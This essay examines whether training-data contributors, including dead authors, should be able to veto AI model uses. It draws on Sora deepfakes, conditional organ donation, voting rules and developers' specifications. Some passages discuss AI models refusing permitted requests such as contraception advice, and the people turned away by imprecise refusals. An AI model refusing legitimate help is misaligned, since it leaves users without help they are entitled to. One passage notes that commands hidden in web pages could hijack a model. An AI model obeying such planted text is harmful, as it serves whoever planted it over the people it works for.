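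A novelist with a known outlook but no recorded objection is a harder case. Suppose he went to prison rather than fight in Korea, wrote four novels against war and died in 1998. He would almost certainly have opposed many military uses of AI. It is much less certain that he would have minded a model learning some of its grammar from his novels, since many pacifist writers are happy for soldiers to read their books. A developer could ask his literary estate and give his outlook a little weight, but it should not claim to know that he would have objected. The inference is safer when a use involves him more directly. If an army wanted a recruitment advertisement in his voice, it would be clear even without a recorded objection that he would have refused.

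Percy Bysshe Shelley, who drowned in 1822, left plenty of political writing. *The Masque of Anarchy* urges a crowd to face armed soldiers without fighting back, but *Hellas*, written two years later, celebrates the armed Greek revolt against Ottoman rule. A scholar could therefore quote him for or against helping Ukraine's army. Everyone who knew him is dead, and the world has changed so much that there may be no answer to what he would think of a language model.

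A wish doesn't lapse just because it is old. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who died ten years after Shelley, left instructions to preserve his body and display it at University College London, and the Prindle Institute notes that people honored them. But it adds that scientists have since collected biological samples from him, and his instructions can't have covered research that nobody had yet imagined. Shelley left no instructions, and his politics give a developer no reason to restrict military work. The model should still avoid telling readers that he endorsed a war he never heard of, for their sake as much as his.

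### Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora

OpenAI's video app Sora gave living people some control over videos of themselves, but at first it let users depict many dead celebrities and historical figures without anyone's permission. Within three weeks of its launch, according to NPR's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'*, fake videos of Martin Luther King Jr. were all over social media. They showed him robbing a grocery store, fleeing the police and saying racist things.

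On October 16, 2025, OpenAI and Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate announced that the company was blocking Sora videos of King while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI said there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, but that public figures and their families should ultimately control how others use their likeness. Estates could ask OpenAI to keep a dead person out of Sora. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*, noted that it was unclear how OpenAI would distinguish public figures from historical ones. Rosenberg, in *Forgiveness Before Permission*, objected that the policy left estates to search the internet for abuse and then ask for its removal. The opt-out did not protect dead people who had no estate or whose estate never noticed the abuse.

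King was killed in 1968 and left no instructions about synthetic video, but he would clearly have hated these clips, and his reputation is the kind of interest that Feinberg thought could survive death. As with a complaint about imitating a living person's voice, the objection doesn't depend on whether footage of King trained the model.

The actor Robin Williams left the rights to his likeness to a charitable foundation and restricted their use for 25 years after his death in 2014. When Sora users made videos of him, his daughter Zelda wrote that "it's NOT what he'd want", and the restriction makes that easy to believe. She also asked people to stop sending her the videos. She made that request on her own behalf, and it would have deserved respect even if her father would have approved of them.

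### What heirs can control

In California, heirs own the rights to a public figure's likeness for 70 years after death. A 2024 law, AB 1836, extended this protection to digital replicas of a dead person's voice or appearance in films, shows and sound recordings. Anyone who makes or distributes one without the heirs' consent owes them at least $10,000. The law exempts news, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, as well as documentaries and historical works that don't pass the replica off as a real recording.

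Other states set different limits, such as 40 years in New York and 100 in Indiana. Georgia's highest court established the right in 1982, when it sided with King's heirs against a company selling plastic busts of him and held that the right to control the commercial use of one's likeness survives death.

These laws treat a likeness as property. California's law covers only people whose likeness had commercial value when they died or gained it because they died, so it does not protect a schoolteacher who left written instructions that nobody should imitate her. It also lets an actor's heirs license his likeness for an advertisement he would have detested, unless he restricted them while he was alive.

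### For the dead, or for the money?

In 2018 a Super Bowl advertisement for Ram trucks played part of a sermon by Martin Luther King Jr., with the approval of the company that manages his estate's licenses. Elsewhere in the sermon, King warned his congregation about advertisers who talk people into spending too much on cars. The King Center, a nonprofit run by his daughter Bernice, said it had not approved the advertisement. In this case the decision belonged to whoever controlled the rights, not to the family as a whole.

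An estate can earn money and still be faithful to the dead person. It may have archives to maintain, and a license can also serve that person's aims. But an estate that wants a model to refuse something on the dead person's behalf should be able to produce evidence, such as a letter, a will or a consistent record of what the person turned down. If it has none, the developer should treat the request as coming from the heirs, and give more weight to their grief than to their lost income.

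Estates with strong rights can already restrict the work of historians and filmmakers. The makers of *Selma*, a 2014 film about Martin Luther King Jr., wrote imitations of his speeches because his estate had licensed the real ones to another studio. A museum might want a model to recreate a speech that nobody recorded. An estate with a veto could allow such recreations for admirers and refuse them for critics.

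Satirists stand to lose more, because families rarely welcome satire of their relatives. In 2009 Joseph Stalin's grandson sued a Russian newspaper for defaming the dictator, and lost. If families had the final say over public figures' likenesses, he could have blocked every unflattering video of Stalin. AB 1836 has exceptions for satire and history, but OpenAI announced its opt-out without any. A developer could do better by refusing realistic fabrications that might deceive people, while allowing obvious satire and clearly labeled reconstructions even if the estate objects. That policy would have stopped the most convincing fakes of King but still allowed some tasteless jokes about him.

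### Speaking through others

Taking part in a decision means hearing other people's reasons, answering questions and sometimes changing one's mind. The dead can't do this, so they have no claim to be heard directly, and somebody else must speak for them. That representative is unusually hard to hold to account. A living writer could correct or dismiss him for misstating her views, but after her death he can go on misstating them for seventy years. Biographers, friends and rival heirs should therefore be free to challenge him with evidence of their own.

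Dead people who recorded an objection can still have a claim to have their data removed, and their views can have a claim to be weighed as far as there is evidence of them. Contributors who care about this can record now which uses they object to and whether a war or an invasion would change their answer, and name someone they trust to handle any other questions. Most of the dead whose writing trained today's models left no such record because they had no reason to expect to need one.

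## What if objections conflict or are themselves unjust?

Suppose a developer gave every contributor a veto over each use of its model, so that a use could go ahead only if nobody objected. If each of *n* contributors objects with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

chance that nobody objects = (1 − p)^n

If a use is so mild that only one person in a thousand would object to it, the chance that nobody objects among just 10,000 contributors is about one in 22,000. With 693 contributors, it is still only about 50%. General-purpose models have many millions of contributors, and objections are often far more common than one in a thousand, as the biobank surveys found.

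Members of a church or a party tend to object together, so people's objections aren't independent. If the 10,000 contributors came in 100 groups of 100, and each group objected as a body with the same probability, the chance that nobody objected would rise to about 90%. But for a model with 100 million contributors in groups of 10,000, the chance would fall back to 0.005%.

The legal scholar Michael Heller used the term "tragedy of the anticommons" for this kind of deadlock, in which a resource goes to waste because too many people can each block its use. *The Dignity-Centric Stack* (2026), which proposes governing data in common, lists it among the objections to such schemes.

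Some contributors would object to a model's refusals. A nurse who spent years answering questions about contraception on a forum might be appalled if a model trained on her answers declined to discuss it. If she could veto refusals and a priest could veto advice, the model could neither answer nor decline. A defender of vetoes could say that they cover only what the model does, since a refusal makes nobody complicit in anything. But then a single opponent could block any use, and the model would do almost nothing.

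### Organs for white patients only

In 1998 the relatives of a white man who had died in Britain agreed to donate his organs on condition that only white patients received them. The authority that allocated organs accepted the offer. According to Hansard (1999), the record of Parliament, the health secretary, Frank Dobson, heard about the case in July 1999 and immediately ordered an investigation.

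UK Transplant's *Bulletin* (2000) summarizes the investigators' report of February 2000. They found that the patients who received the organs would have received them anyway, so the condition had made no practical difference. They still considered accepting it "clearly abhorrent" and were worried that nobody had thought to stop it. They condemned every condition on a donation, not just racist ones, because people donate organs altruistically and because organs should go to the patients in greatest need.

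Neither reason supports such a broad ban. A donor who wants children to come first is surely altruistic. And if a family withdraws its offer because officials reject the condition, the neediest patient doesn't get the organ either. Raza, Herring and colleagues (2025) review these criticisms in *Should conditional deceased organ donation be permitted?*, including the argument that an offer made for a bad reason may still be worth accepting if it saves lives. Officials also applied the ban to people it was never aimed at, such as Laura Ashworth, whose dying wish was to give a kidney to her mother. They turned her mother down. Since 2010, British policy has let families request that an organ go to a relative or close friend, as long as the donation doesn't depend on the request being granted and no patient in the most urgent need loses out.

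Michael Volk and Peter Ubel, whom Raza and colleagues quote, give a better reason for rejecting the 1998 condition. They argue that a racial condition discriminates on irrelevant grounds and adds to the hardship of people society already treats harshly. Officials who carry out the condition are themselves discriminating, on behalf of a health service that owes every patient equal treatment. This is why accepting it was wrong even though no patient lost an organ.

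For *Should We Reject Donated Organs on Moral Grounds* (2015), Moorlock, Ives and colleagues interviewed 40 potential donors, patients and transplant staff. Most preferred donations without conditions, but many thought saving lives could justify accepting even the racist offer. Staff were more inclined to accept losing an occasional organ to maintain a system people can trust. Moorlock and colleagues call a rejected organ *absolute waste*, and the benefit lost when an organ goes to a less suitable patient *relative waste*. They think accepting some conditional offers could reduce waste overall, unless so many donors started adding conditions that the relative waste outweighed the gain.

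A developer can't use the argument from absolute waste, because its users lose almost nothing when it turns away one contributor's writing.

### Declining to give and directing a gift

The Human Tissue Authority's *Code F* (2023), which guides British transplant staff, lets donors limit what they donate and for what purpose, but not which groups of people may receive an organ.

If a man refuses to donate his organs because he hates some of the patients, no patient gets them. His motive is ugly, but none of the patients had a right to his organs. If he instead donates on the condition that only white patients benefit, he needs the health service to sort patients by race for him.

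Suppose someone objects to Muslims using a model trained on his forum posts. If he asks the developer to leave the posts out of its next model, the developer can agree without approving of his reason or treating any user differently. If he demands that the model refuse to help Muslims, the developer should ignore him, because he is asking it to discriminate.

The pacifist poet objects to a use, briefings on air strikes, so her objection is more like agreeing to research but not to transplants. If she wanted the model to refuse soldiers any help, even with a tax return or a sick child, she would be excluding a class of people. A rule that takes her objection into account should therefore describe the task rather than the person requesting it.

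Some cases are harder to classify. According to The Independent's *How a dead man provoked an ethical dilemma*, British families sometimes asked that a non-smoker's lungs not go to a smoker, or that the liver of a child killed by a drunk driver not go to an alcoholic. These families also wanted to choose among patients, though it is easy to sympathize with them. A limit on use can also exclude people without naming them. For example, almost everyone turned away under a rule against helping anyone plan a Ramadan fast would be Muslim.

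Under Code F, British transplant staff would commit an offence if they used an organ knowing that the donor's condition would not be met, because the consent would not be valid. They have to leave the organ unused as long as the condition stands. Similarly, a developer offered data on an unjust condition should decline the data instead of obeying the condition or breaking its word.

### Five filters and four objections

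A developer that wants to give weight to contributors' objections has to decide which ones count. It could ask whether the objector is sincere, whether the use is connected to what she contributed, and whether people who don't share her religion or philosophy could accept her reason. It could also ask whether honoring the objection would discriminate against anyone, and how much it would burden other people. The table applies these questions to four demands that a model refuse something.

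| Filter | Choosing targets for weapons | Advice on contraception | Helping members of another faith | Imitating the objector's voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | Usually | Usually | Often | Usually |
| Connected to the contribution | Weakly, unless the data were specialized | Weakly | Weakly | Yes, and to her identity |
| Reason others could accept | Yes, if it is the risk to civilians | Not if it is religious doctrine | No | Yes |
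| No discrimination | Passes | Doubtful, since women lose most | Fails | Passes |
| Low cost to others | Disputed | No | No | Yes, if parody stays possible |

A sincerity test would exclude few objections, because even bigoted ones can be sincere. Sincerity is also hard to check. American draft boards could question conscientious objectors one at a time, but no developer can interview a million people. The test is mainly useful against campaigns that submit objections in the names of people who never made them.

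Requiring a close connection between a contributor's work and the behavior they object to would exclude most contributors to a general-purpose model, including the poet. A close connection can strengthen a reasonable objection, but this requirement would also let in some unjust objections that deserve no weight. Suppose one scholar's commentaries are a model's main source on a scripture that two faiths share. His work is closely connected to the help the model gives readers of the other faith, but he still shouldn't be able to stop it.

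The filter about reasons comes from political philosophy. John Rawls argued that citizens who decide basic political questions owe one another reasons that people of other faiths could reasonably accept. That standard suits a model that serves people of every faith and none, but it would exclude many of the religious concerns that De Vries and colleagues wanted biobanks to take seriously. The two positions are compatible, because a contributor needs a generally acceptable reason to ask that the model turn other people away, but not to ask that her own work be left out.

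Discriminatory objections should get no weight. If a developer gave a little weight to each objection to helping people of another faith, enough such objections could make the model refuse to help them. The burden of honoring an objection, by contrast, comes in degrees, so it should affect how much the objection weighs, not whether it counts.

Only the objection to voice imitation passes every filter, and it supports a narrow veto. The objection to helping another faith should be given no weight. A priest who thinks contraception is sinful can ask for his sermons to be left out of the training data, but his doctrine is no reason to refuse a stranger advice about it. He would have a better case if the model urged contraception on a woman who had said she didn't want it, because she would object too. The objection to choosing targets deserves some weight but isn't decisive, because the connection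 is usually weak and refusing may also lead to deaths.

### What a refusal costs the person asking

A woman who has had unprotected sex on a Saturday night may need to know quickly which emergency contraceptive to take, because the pills work better the sooner she takes them. If a model refuses to tell her, she may find the information elsewhere within minutes, or she may wait for a pharmacy to open. She would have fewer places to look if every large developer deferred to the same objectors. A refusal would hurt her most if she had no doctor to call.

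Users also lose help with things nobody objected to, because refusals are imprecise. Suppose one request in a million asks for help choosing a target, and a model that tries to refuse such requests wrongly refuses one in a thousand of the others. It will turn away about 1,000 people for every request it was meant to stop. They might include a historian of the Blitz, a novelist and a medic. Blocking a rare use can therefore deny help to many people with legitimate requests, even if almost everyone agrees that the use is wrong.

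The remaining loss is *equal treatment*. The condition in 1998 did not change who received the organs, but many people were rightly outraged by it. Similarly, a Muslim has a serious complaint if a model refuses him because of his faith, even if another model answers him a second later.

If the developer wronged the poet by using her work without asking, it shouldn't pay that debt with somebody else's medical advice.

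### Why should contributors count for more than anyone else?

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) argues that decisions about AI should reflect the preferences of everyone it affects, which will often mean the public at large. By that standard, the poet should have the same say as a neighbor who never published anything, and a family living near the target of an air strike should have far more than either. It is not obvious why writing poems should give her more say.

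The best reason to listen to an objector whose work helped train a model is that the developer took the work without asking and can't easily give it back. Suppose a club builds its hall partly with timber it took from her yard without permission. She would have a complaint that a passer-by wouldn't. If the club can't return the timber without pulling down the hall, it should at least listen to her about what goes on inside. The usefulness of her work is a poor reason, because her share of the training data is minute and even a large supplier doesn't normally get to run its customer's business.

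Many contributors are in her position. Ajmani and colleagues use the term *reluctant data contributor* for someone who would withdraw her data from AI training if she knew about it and had the choice. Like the volunteer moderator Sabrina, such people often have no way out except to stop taking part, whereas the neighbor doesn't need one because nobody enlisted her.

This argument gives contributors a claim to be heard that bystanders lack, and perhaps a little extra weight in close cases. It is strongest for people who never agreed to the use of their data and weak for a labeler who took the job knowing its purpose. It also gives each person the same standing however much they wrote, so someone who wrote a million words of forum posts shouldn't count a hundred times as much as someone who wrote 10,000.

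Contributors' objections should get only a little extra weight, because contributors aren't representative of the people a model affects. They write more than most people do, and often in English. Someone who has never been online may still live in a city that an officer attacks with a model's help. Bachmann and colleagues accept that some groups may deserve more weight, but they want people to set the weights democratically, such as through a council that takes expert advice. When contributors disagree with the people who would bear the gravest consequences, those people should usually prevail.

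### Four ways to count objections

A contributor who has no veto also achieves little by withdrawing. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), which proposes that people decide together whether to consent to data collection, cites the argument that one person's refusal leaves a company's wider practices unchanged. Contributors who want to affect a model's behavior therefore need some rule for combining their objections.

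Developers already combine people's judgments when they train models on ratings of answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that these methods compress raters' preferences into a single score, so when raters disagree, training settles what the model should prefer. But no one has openly chosen a rule for settling those disagreements.

The choice of rule can change the outcome. Imagine 100 contributors, ten of whom belong to a small religious community whose sacred chants are in the training data. Forty of the 100 object to the model choosing targets for weapons, and 55 object to advice on contraception. Twelve object to imitations of the chants, including nine of the community's ten members. Compare four rules:

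- *Majority*: the model refuses if more than 50 people object.
- *Supermajority*: it refuses if at least 67 object.
- *Majority with a minority exemption*: it also refuses to imitate a community's own material if four-fifths of that community object.
- *Thresholds by gravity*: 25 objections are enough for a use that may kill, and other uses require 67.

| Rule | Choosing targets | Contraception advice | Imitating the chants |
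|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Allow | Refuse | Allow |
| Supermajority | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Majority with a minority exemption | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
| Thresholds by gravity | Refuse | Allow | Allow |

The four rules produce four different models from the same opinions. Under a simple majority, the model refuses to give women contraception advice because 55 people disapprove, though most of those 55 would lose little if it gave the advice. The supermajority rule protects users' access to help, but the 40 objections to killing have no effect. The minority exemption protects the chants, but somebody must decide which communities qualify and what belongs to them.

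Setting a lower threshold of objections for graver matters works best for weapons, since more caution makes sense when a mistake would be fatal. But refusing may be fatal too, so it might be wiser for 25 objections to trigger a careful review than an automatic refusal. People also disagree about what is grave. Someone who believes that some contraceptives destroy embryos will want the lower threshold for advice on them too.

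All four rules count heads and ignore how strongly people object. They also treat the choice as one between helping and refusing, although a model can often respond in several ways. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, study rules that use more information. Each person ranks the possible responses and marks the ones she finds acceptable. In one of their rules, the *disapproval veto core*, a group can block a response if all its members find it unacceptable and

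share of responses that every member prefers to it > 1 − the group's share of the voters

Suppose there are four possible responses and 30 of 100 people rank the same one last. They prefer the other three, or 75% of the responses, to it. That is more than the 70% required for a group of their size, so they can block it. A group of 20 would need more than 80%, so it couldn't block the response. The rule gives a minority blocking power in proportion to its size, but only over what it likes least.

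Its weakness is that a response most people reject can survive if the objectors don't agree on what would be better. Dong and colleagues therefore prefer a version that divides the size of the group by the number of people who approve of the response, rather than by the total number of voters. In the example, 21 people could then block the response if the other 79 approved of it, and no response that a majority rejects could survive.

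They compared the rules on 319 cases in which people had ranked four AI responses to an ethical prompt and could flag any as unacceptable. In 50 cases, simple majority rule allowed a response that the disapproval veto core would have blocked. In 52 cases, the disapproval veto core allowed a response that fewer than half the people accepted. The combined version avoided both errors.

In 175 of the 319 cases, at least one response was acceptable to everyone. This suggests that some conflicts disappear when the model has options besides helping or refusing. For example, it might explain how a contraceptive works without recommending it. With millions of contributors, though, any given response would probably draw an objection from someone, and one that offends no contributor may be too bland to help the user.

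Under these rules, an objection counts whatever the reason for it. If 30 of the 100 people despised a religious minority, they could use the disapproval veto core to block the one response that treated its members as equals. A developer would have to exclude discriminatory objections before counting the rest. Dong and colleagues also assume that people answer honestly, but an organized group could pretend to hate a response to block it.

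## What say do contributors have now?

If contributors had a direct say in what models do, it would probably appear in developers' rules for model behavior. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution both protect some people outside the conversation, which raises the question of whether those protections cover contributors such as the pacifist poet.

### Creators in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI released the first draft of its Model Spec in May 2024. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) includes an objective to consider how models might help or hurt many groups of people, including "content creators." This came close to giving creators a claim to be weighed, but it covered only benefits and harms, and the briefings on air operations don't harm the poet in the ordinary sense. It also didn't depend on contributing training data, since "content creators" includes a songwriter whose work was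 never used for training but not a patient whose records were.

By October 2025, the overview of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) no longer mentioned content creators. The spec's goals mention users, developers and humanity as a whole. It still has a rule headed "Respect creators and their rights", which is a *root* rule, so no customer or user can override it. The rule consists of one sentence about creators, their work and their intellectual property, followed by two examples. In one, a user asks for the lyrics of a song still under copyright, and the model declines but offers to analyze the song's themes. In the other, a user wants to get past a news site's paywall.

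The poet could rely on this rule if an officer asked the model for the full text of her poems, but not if the officer asked for a briefing that contained none of them. The rule protects whoever owns a work, so a publisher that had bought the copyright could also rely on it, as could a poet whose work OpenAI had never used.

The Model Spec also ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's rules come first, then those of businesses that build on the model, then those of users. Text that the model reads, such as a web page, has no authority unless one of these three grants it. If a model came across the poet's objection on her website while researching a briefing, it should not treat it as an instruction. Without this rule, anyone could hijack a model by hiding commands in a web page. But the rule also means that she can get the model to honor her objection only by persuading OpenAI.

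When OpenAI revised the document in February 2025, it said it intended the section on refusals to cover every reason its models should have for refusing a request. A contributor's objection therefore has an effect only if it happens to match one of the listed reasons, such as dangerous information, privacy or hateful content.

### From changing minds to manipulating voters

The 2024 draft had no separate rule on political manipulation. The closest thing to one was a default, "Don't try to change anyone's mind", which covered how the model itself should treat users. In the example, a user insists that the Earth is flat, and the model mentions the scientific consensus and then leaves him to his opinion.

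The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* goes through, has a rule against political manipulation beside the one on creators. In October 2025, the rule prohibited content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups, such as a letter telling 32-year-old Black men why they should support abortion bans. It allowed persuasion aimed at a broad audience, so the model should write a speech for a candidate if asked. If a father of two daughters asks the model to talk him out of his vote, it should give him general arguments instead of tailored ones. OpenAI's reason is that people could otherwise get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

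Under this rule, the party that wants to close the border could have its leaflet, as long as the leaflet didn't play on the fears of a chosen group. OpenAI's usage policies would help the essayist Ines more. According to the same document, they also prohibited political campaigning and producing political messages at scale, so even an honest leaflet might break that ban. This is close to the veto Ines wanted, but OpenAI decided on the ban and can lift it without asking her, and it also stops campaigns for refugees.

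### The rewrite of October 2026

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values. It put faithfulness to people's intentions first, followed by avoiding harm, being honest and open, supporting human agency, and acting with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Contributors' objections could be such a situation, and care looks the most promising of the five values for them. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes care as attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social and professional norms.

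A Japanese comparison of the old and new texts, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), is more specific about whom the model should consider. Care extends beyond the user to people who appear in the work and people who use or rely on the result. For a briefing on an air strike, that could include the residents of the target area and the pilots. The poet neither appears in the briefing nor relies on it. Another principle requires explicit permission before the model does anything with side effects on other people beyond what social norms accept, but the briefing has no such effect on her.

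Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version of the Model Spec with the old one line by line in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them philosophically and practically similar. The ranking of instructions and the red lines, a short list of uses that OpenAI rules out everywhere, were fundamentally the same. In their 2025 wording, the red lines include war crimes, mass surveillance and targeted or large-scale manipulation. Many contributors would object to all of these, but the red lines protect the victims and would be just as necessary if every contributor approved of these uses. The wording also mentions "acts of violence", but OpenAI supplies the Pentagon, so it evidently doesn't read this as ruling out lawful war.

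Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI asked the public where they disagree with the new balance. Contributors can respond, as can people who have never published anything.

### Anthropic's constitution

The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 describes Claude as shaped by the record of human civilization, and treats that record as a better source of ethics than anything the company could write itself. This acknowledges a debt to humanity as a whole, but it gives no individual writer a claim over how Claude behaves.

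Claude takes instructions from three kinds of *principals*: Anthropic, businesses that build on the model, and users. It should also care about the interests of other people. For example, if Claude negotiates for a user, it should be honest and considerate toward the other side without representing them. Claude should not help anyone infringe creators' rights, although it may analyze, briefly quote and parody their work. It should be even-handed on politics by default and make the best case for most positions when asked. It must not influence people by exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their reason.

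A model trained on the constitution has more room to count the poet's objection as one moral consideration among others, because the constitution relies more on judgment than on fixed rules. Nothing in it suggests giving her objection more weight than her neighbor's. Under both companies' rules, she has standing as the owner of a work or as someone the output affects, and she gains no further standing from having helped to train the model.

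### Tools that work on data

Contributors have more influence over what goes into a model than over what it does. The table lists the main tools, who can use each one, and whether that tool can single out a particular use, such as military work.

| Tool | Who can use it | Claim it serves | Can it single out one use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt and newer signals | Whoever runs the website | Removal from future crawls | Only broad types, such as search or AI training |
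| Company opt-outs | Mostly account holders | Removal from future training | Rarely |
| European rights to object and to erasure | Anyone the data identify | Removal | In principle, if the developer handles the data separately for that use |
| Purpose limits on health data | Mostly lawmakers and ethics committees | A veto that others exercise | Yes |
| Use-restricting licenses | The copyright owner | A veto, if the license binds | Yes, on paper |
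| Unlearning | The developer | Removal after training | No |

None of them entitles contributors to have their objections heard or weighed. Sora's personal controls could target a particular use, but they covered people's likenesses, not their data.

### Asking crawlers to stay away

A site owner can use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers, by name, not to visit certain pages. Some companies run separate crawlers, so an owner can disallow OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, and still allow its search crawler. The owner has to know the crawlers' names, and new ones keep appearing. The file also has no effect on copies that someone has already collected or reposted on another site.

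These requests multiplied soon after ChatGPT appeared. Shayne Longpre and colleagues audited 14,000 web domains for *Consent in Crisis* (2024). They found that within a year, robots.txt files had barred AI crawlers from about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used training corpus, and from 28% of the text from the most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted about 45% of the corpus and often contradicted the same sites' robots.txt files.

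*Is Misinformation More Open?*, a 2025 study by Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, found that the share of reputable news sites blocking at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025. Only about 9% of misinformation sites did so. If developers obey these requests not to crawl, reputable sites will disappear from the training data faster than misinformation sites. A moral objector who withdraws good writing may therefore leave the model slightly worse for everyone.

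Some crawlers ignore robots.txt. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge crawlers for access, reported that about 13% of AI bots' requests did so in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3% at the end of 2024. TollBit profits from publishers' worries about this, so its numbers deserve some caution. Robots.txt carries more weight in the EU than in the United States. Copyright owners in the EU can reserve their works from commercial text and data mining, and companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models promise to follow robots.txt.

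Newer signals let a site owner say a little more. The internet company Cloudflare introduced three in 2025, covering search, AI training, and feeding a page to a model while it answers a question. Creative Commons, which writes free licenses for creative work, proposed signals that year for requesting credit or something in return, such as money or open models. But the poet can't use these signals to allow use by schools and refuse use by armies, and a developer with a single general-purpose model couldn't honor that request anyway.

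### Opting out with the company

Companies that offer opt-outs do so through an account setting or a form. When a ChatGPT user turns off training, OpenAI stops adding that user's new conversations to its training data. Anthropic introduced a similar setting in 2025 and said that turning it off later would not affect training already begun or finished.

The settings cover only what a person does inside the company's own product. In May 2024, OpenAI announced Media Manager, a tool that would let creators identify their works elsewhere on the web and state how they wanted the company to treat them. OpenAI aimed to have it ready by 2025 but had not released it when the year began. Such a tool could in theory have recorded moral conditions on particular uses. The existing settings only let people allow or refuse training, like a biobank that offers only blanket consent or none.

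### The European rights to object and to erasure

European data protection law gives people rights over data that identify them. A company that trains on personal data without consent usually relies on its *legitimate interests*, a legal ground that requires it to balance its purposes against people's rights. Anyone whose data it uses may then object for reasons specific to their situation. The company must stop using that person's data unless it has compelling grounds to continue. If the objection succeeds, the person can also ask the company to erase the data.

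Meta gave European adults a form to object before it began training on their public Facebook and Instagram posts in May 2025. A court in Cologne refused to stop the training, partly because people could keep their posts out of it. Anyone who objected after training began could affect only later training.

The law seems well suited to moral objections, since a person's convictions are surely part of her situation. The poet could object to the processing of her signed poems for a model that serves armies. However, the right covers only the processing of her data, and the ministry's briefing contains nothing about her. She would have to argue that the model still holds her data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, advised that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting those data is insignificant.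 If the model can recite her poems under her name, she has some basis for her argument. If it learned only a little grammar from them, the law offers her very little, even though her moral objection is the same.

### Health data and the one use a law can forbid

Under European law, a hospital that collects records to treat patients can't use them for an incompatible purpose, although the law makes generous exceptions for scientific research. American rules are looser and let a hospital share records freely once it has removed the identifying details in the prescribed way.

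General-purpose training makes purpose limits harder to apply. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for recordings of brain activity. Older models learned a single task from labeled data. To train a seizure detector, for instance, experts marked every stretch of a recording as "seizure" or "non-seizure". A patient could be told what the model was for, and that purpose was unlikely to change. A brain foundation model instead learns from unlabeled recordings by predicting sections that its developers have hidden. It can then take on new tasks after seeing very few examples. One such model, BrainWave, needed only five examples to detect early Alzheimer's disease accurately.

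Developers therefore don't need to know the eventual uses when they collect the data. Hanley and colleagues report that developers are repurposing clinical datasets collected decades ago for open-ended applications, often combining them with recordings from commercial devices. The company Muse has begun to put such models into sleep-tracking headbands. A patient who had a scan to help epilepsy research may have contributed to a consumer product, and nobody can say what else the model will do. Hanley and colleagues suggest that the field move from ownership and copyright toward stewardship, dignity and collective governance.

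The European Health Data Space, a 2025 regulation, will allow researchers and companies to apply from 2029 for access to health records held across the EU, for purposes that include training AI. It forbids some uses, including advertising, setting insurance premiums and developing harmful products such as tobacco or weaponry. People can opt out without giving a reason, and can later reverse that decision.

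Unlike any of the web tools, the weapons ban allows a person's data to be used for medicine but not for weapons. It works because a public body must approve each project before it gets the data. The ban also covers the data of people who don't object to weapons. A patient who objects to a use the legislators didn't ban, such as research on contraception, can refuse it only by also opting out of every other use that the national rules don't let her separate from it.

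### Licenses with morals

A contributor can use a license to state what she objects to. In 2002 the programmer Douglas Crockford released some software on condition that people use it "for Good, not Evil". By his account, IBM's lawyers asked for an exception, and he granted it. Later licenses are more precise. The Hippocratic License, which Coraline Ada Ehmke wrote in 2019, requires users to respect human rights. Its third version lets authors add modules, including one against military activities.

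Responsible AI Licenses, or RAILs, apply the same idea to models, data and code. BLOOM, a language model built by more than a thousand researchers, came out in 2022 under a license that forbids uses such as exploiting minors and predicting who will commit crimes. Anyone who passes on the model or an adapted version must pass on the restrictions too. But developers usually set these conditions for users, so the conditions reflect the developers' morals. Meta's terms for its Llama models prohibited military use until November 2024, when the company made an exception for American defense and security agencies and their contractors. Meta could do this because it had set the ban itself, and the people whose writing had trained Llama had no part in either decision.

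Suppose the poet attaches a license to her website that forbids military use. A license gives permission for something the law would otherwise prohibit, so it can impose conditions only on people who need that permission. In June 2025, a federal judge in California held that Anthropic's training on books it had bought was fair use, which requires no permission. Other courts may decide differently about other material. But where training is lawful without her consent, a developer can ignore her copyright conditions, just as a critic can quote a poem in a hostile review.

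Her terms might still bind a developer as a contract if the developer agreed to them. Someone who clicks "I accept" before downloading a dataset has probably agreed, but a developer whose crawler collects an open page has not obviously agreed to anything. A federal court has let programmers pursue a claim that GitHub and OpenAI broke open-source licenses in building a coding assistant. Those licenses' disputed conditions are mainly about credit, which is much easier to define than evil. If a court did enforce the poet's condition, the developer's easiest response would be to remove her poems and keep working with the defense ministry.

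### For any purpose

Many programmers think such licenses are wrong in principle. The first freedom in the Free Software Foundation's definition of free software is to run the program as you wish, for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative's definition rules out discrimination against any field of endeavor, such as business or genetic research. When the developers of a program called GPU added a ban on military use to its license in 2006, the program stopped being free software under the foundation's definition.

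Richard Stallman, who founded the movement, compares use restrictions to selling pens with conditions on what the buyer may write. He doubts that a license would deter anyone willing to commit torture. He also thinks that if authors could impose their own conditions, users would face a different set with every program. An ordinary computer runs thousands of programs. One author might forbid slaughterhouses to use his program, another might forbid abortion clinics, and a third the police. A hospital would have to check every program's conditions before installing it, which is the same anticommons problem that arises with objectors.

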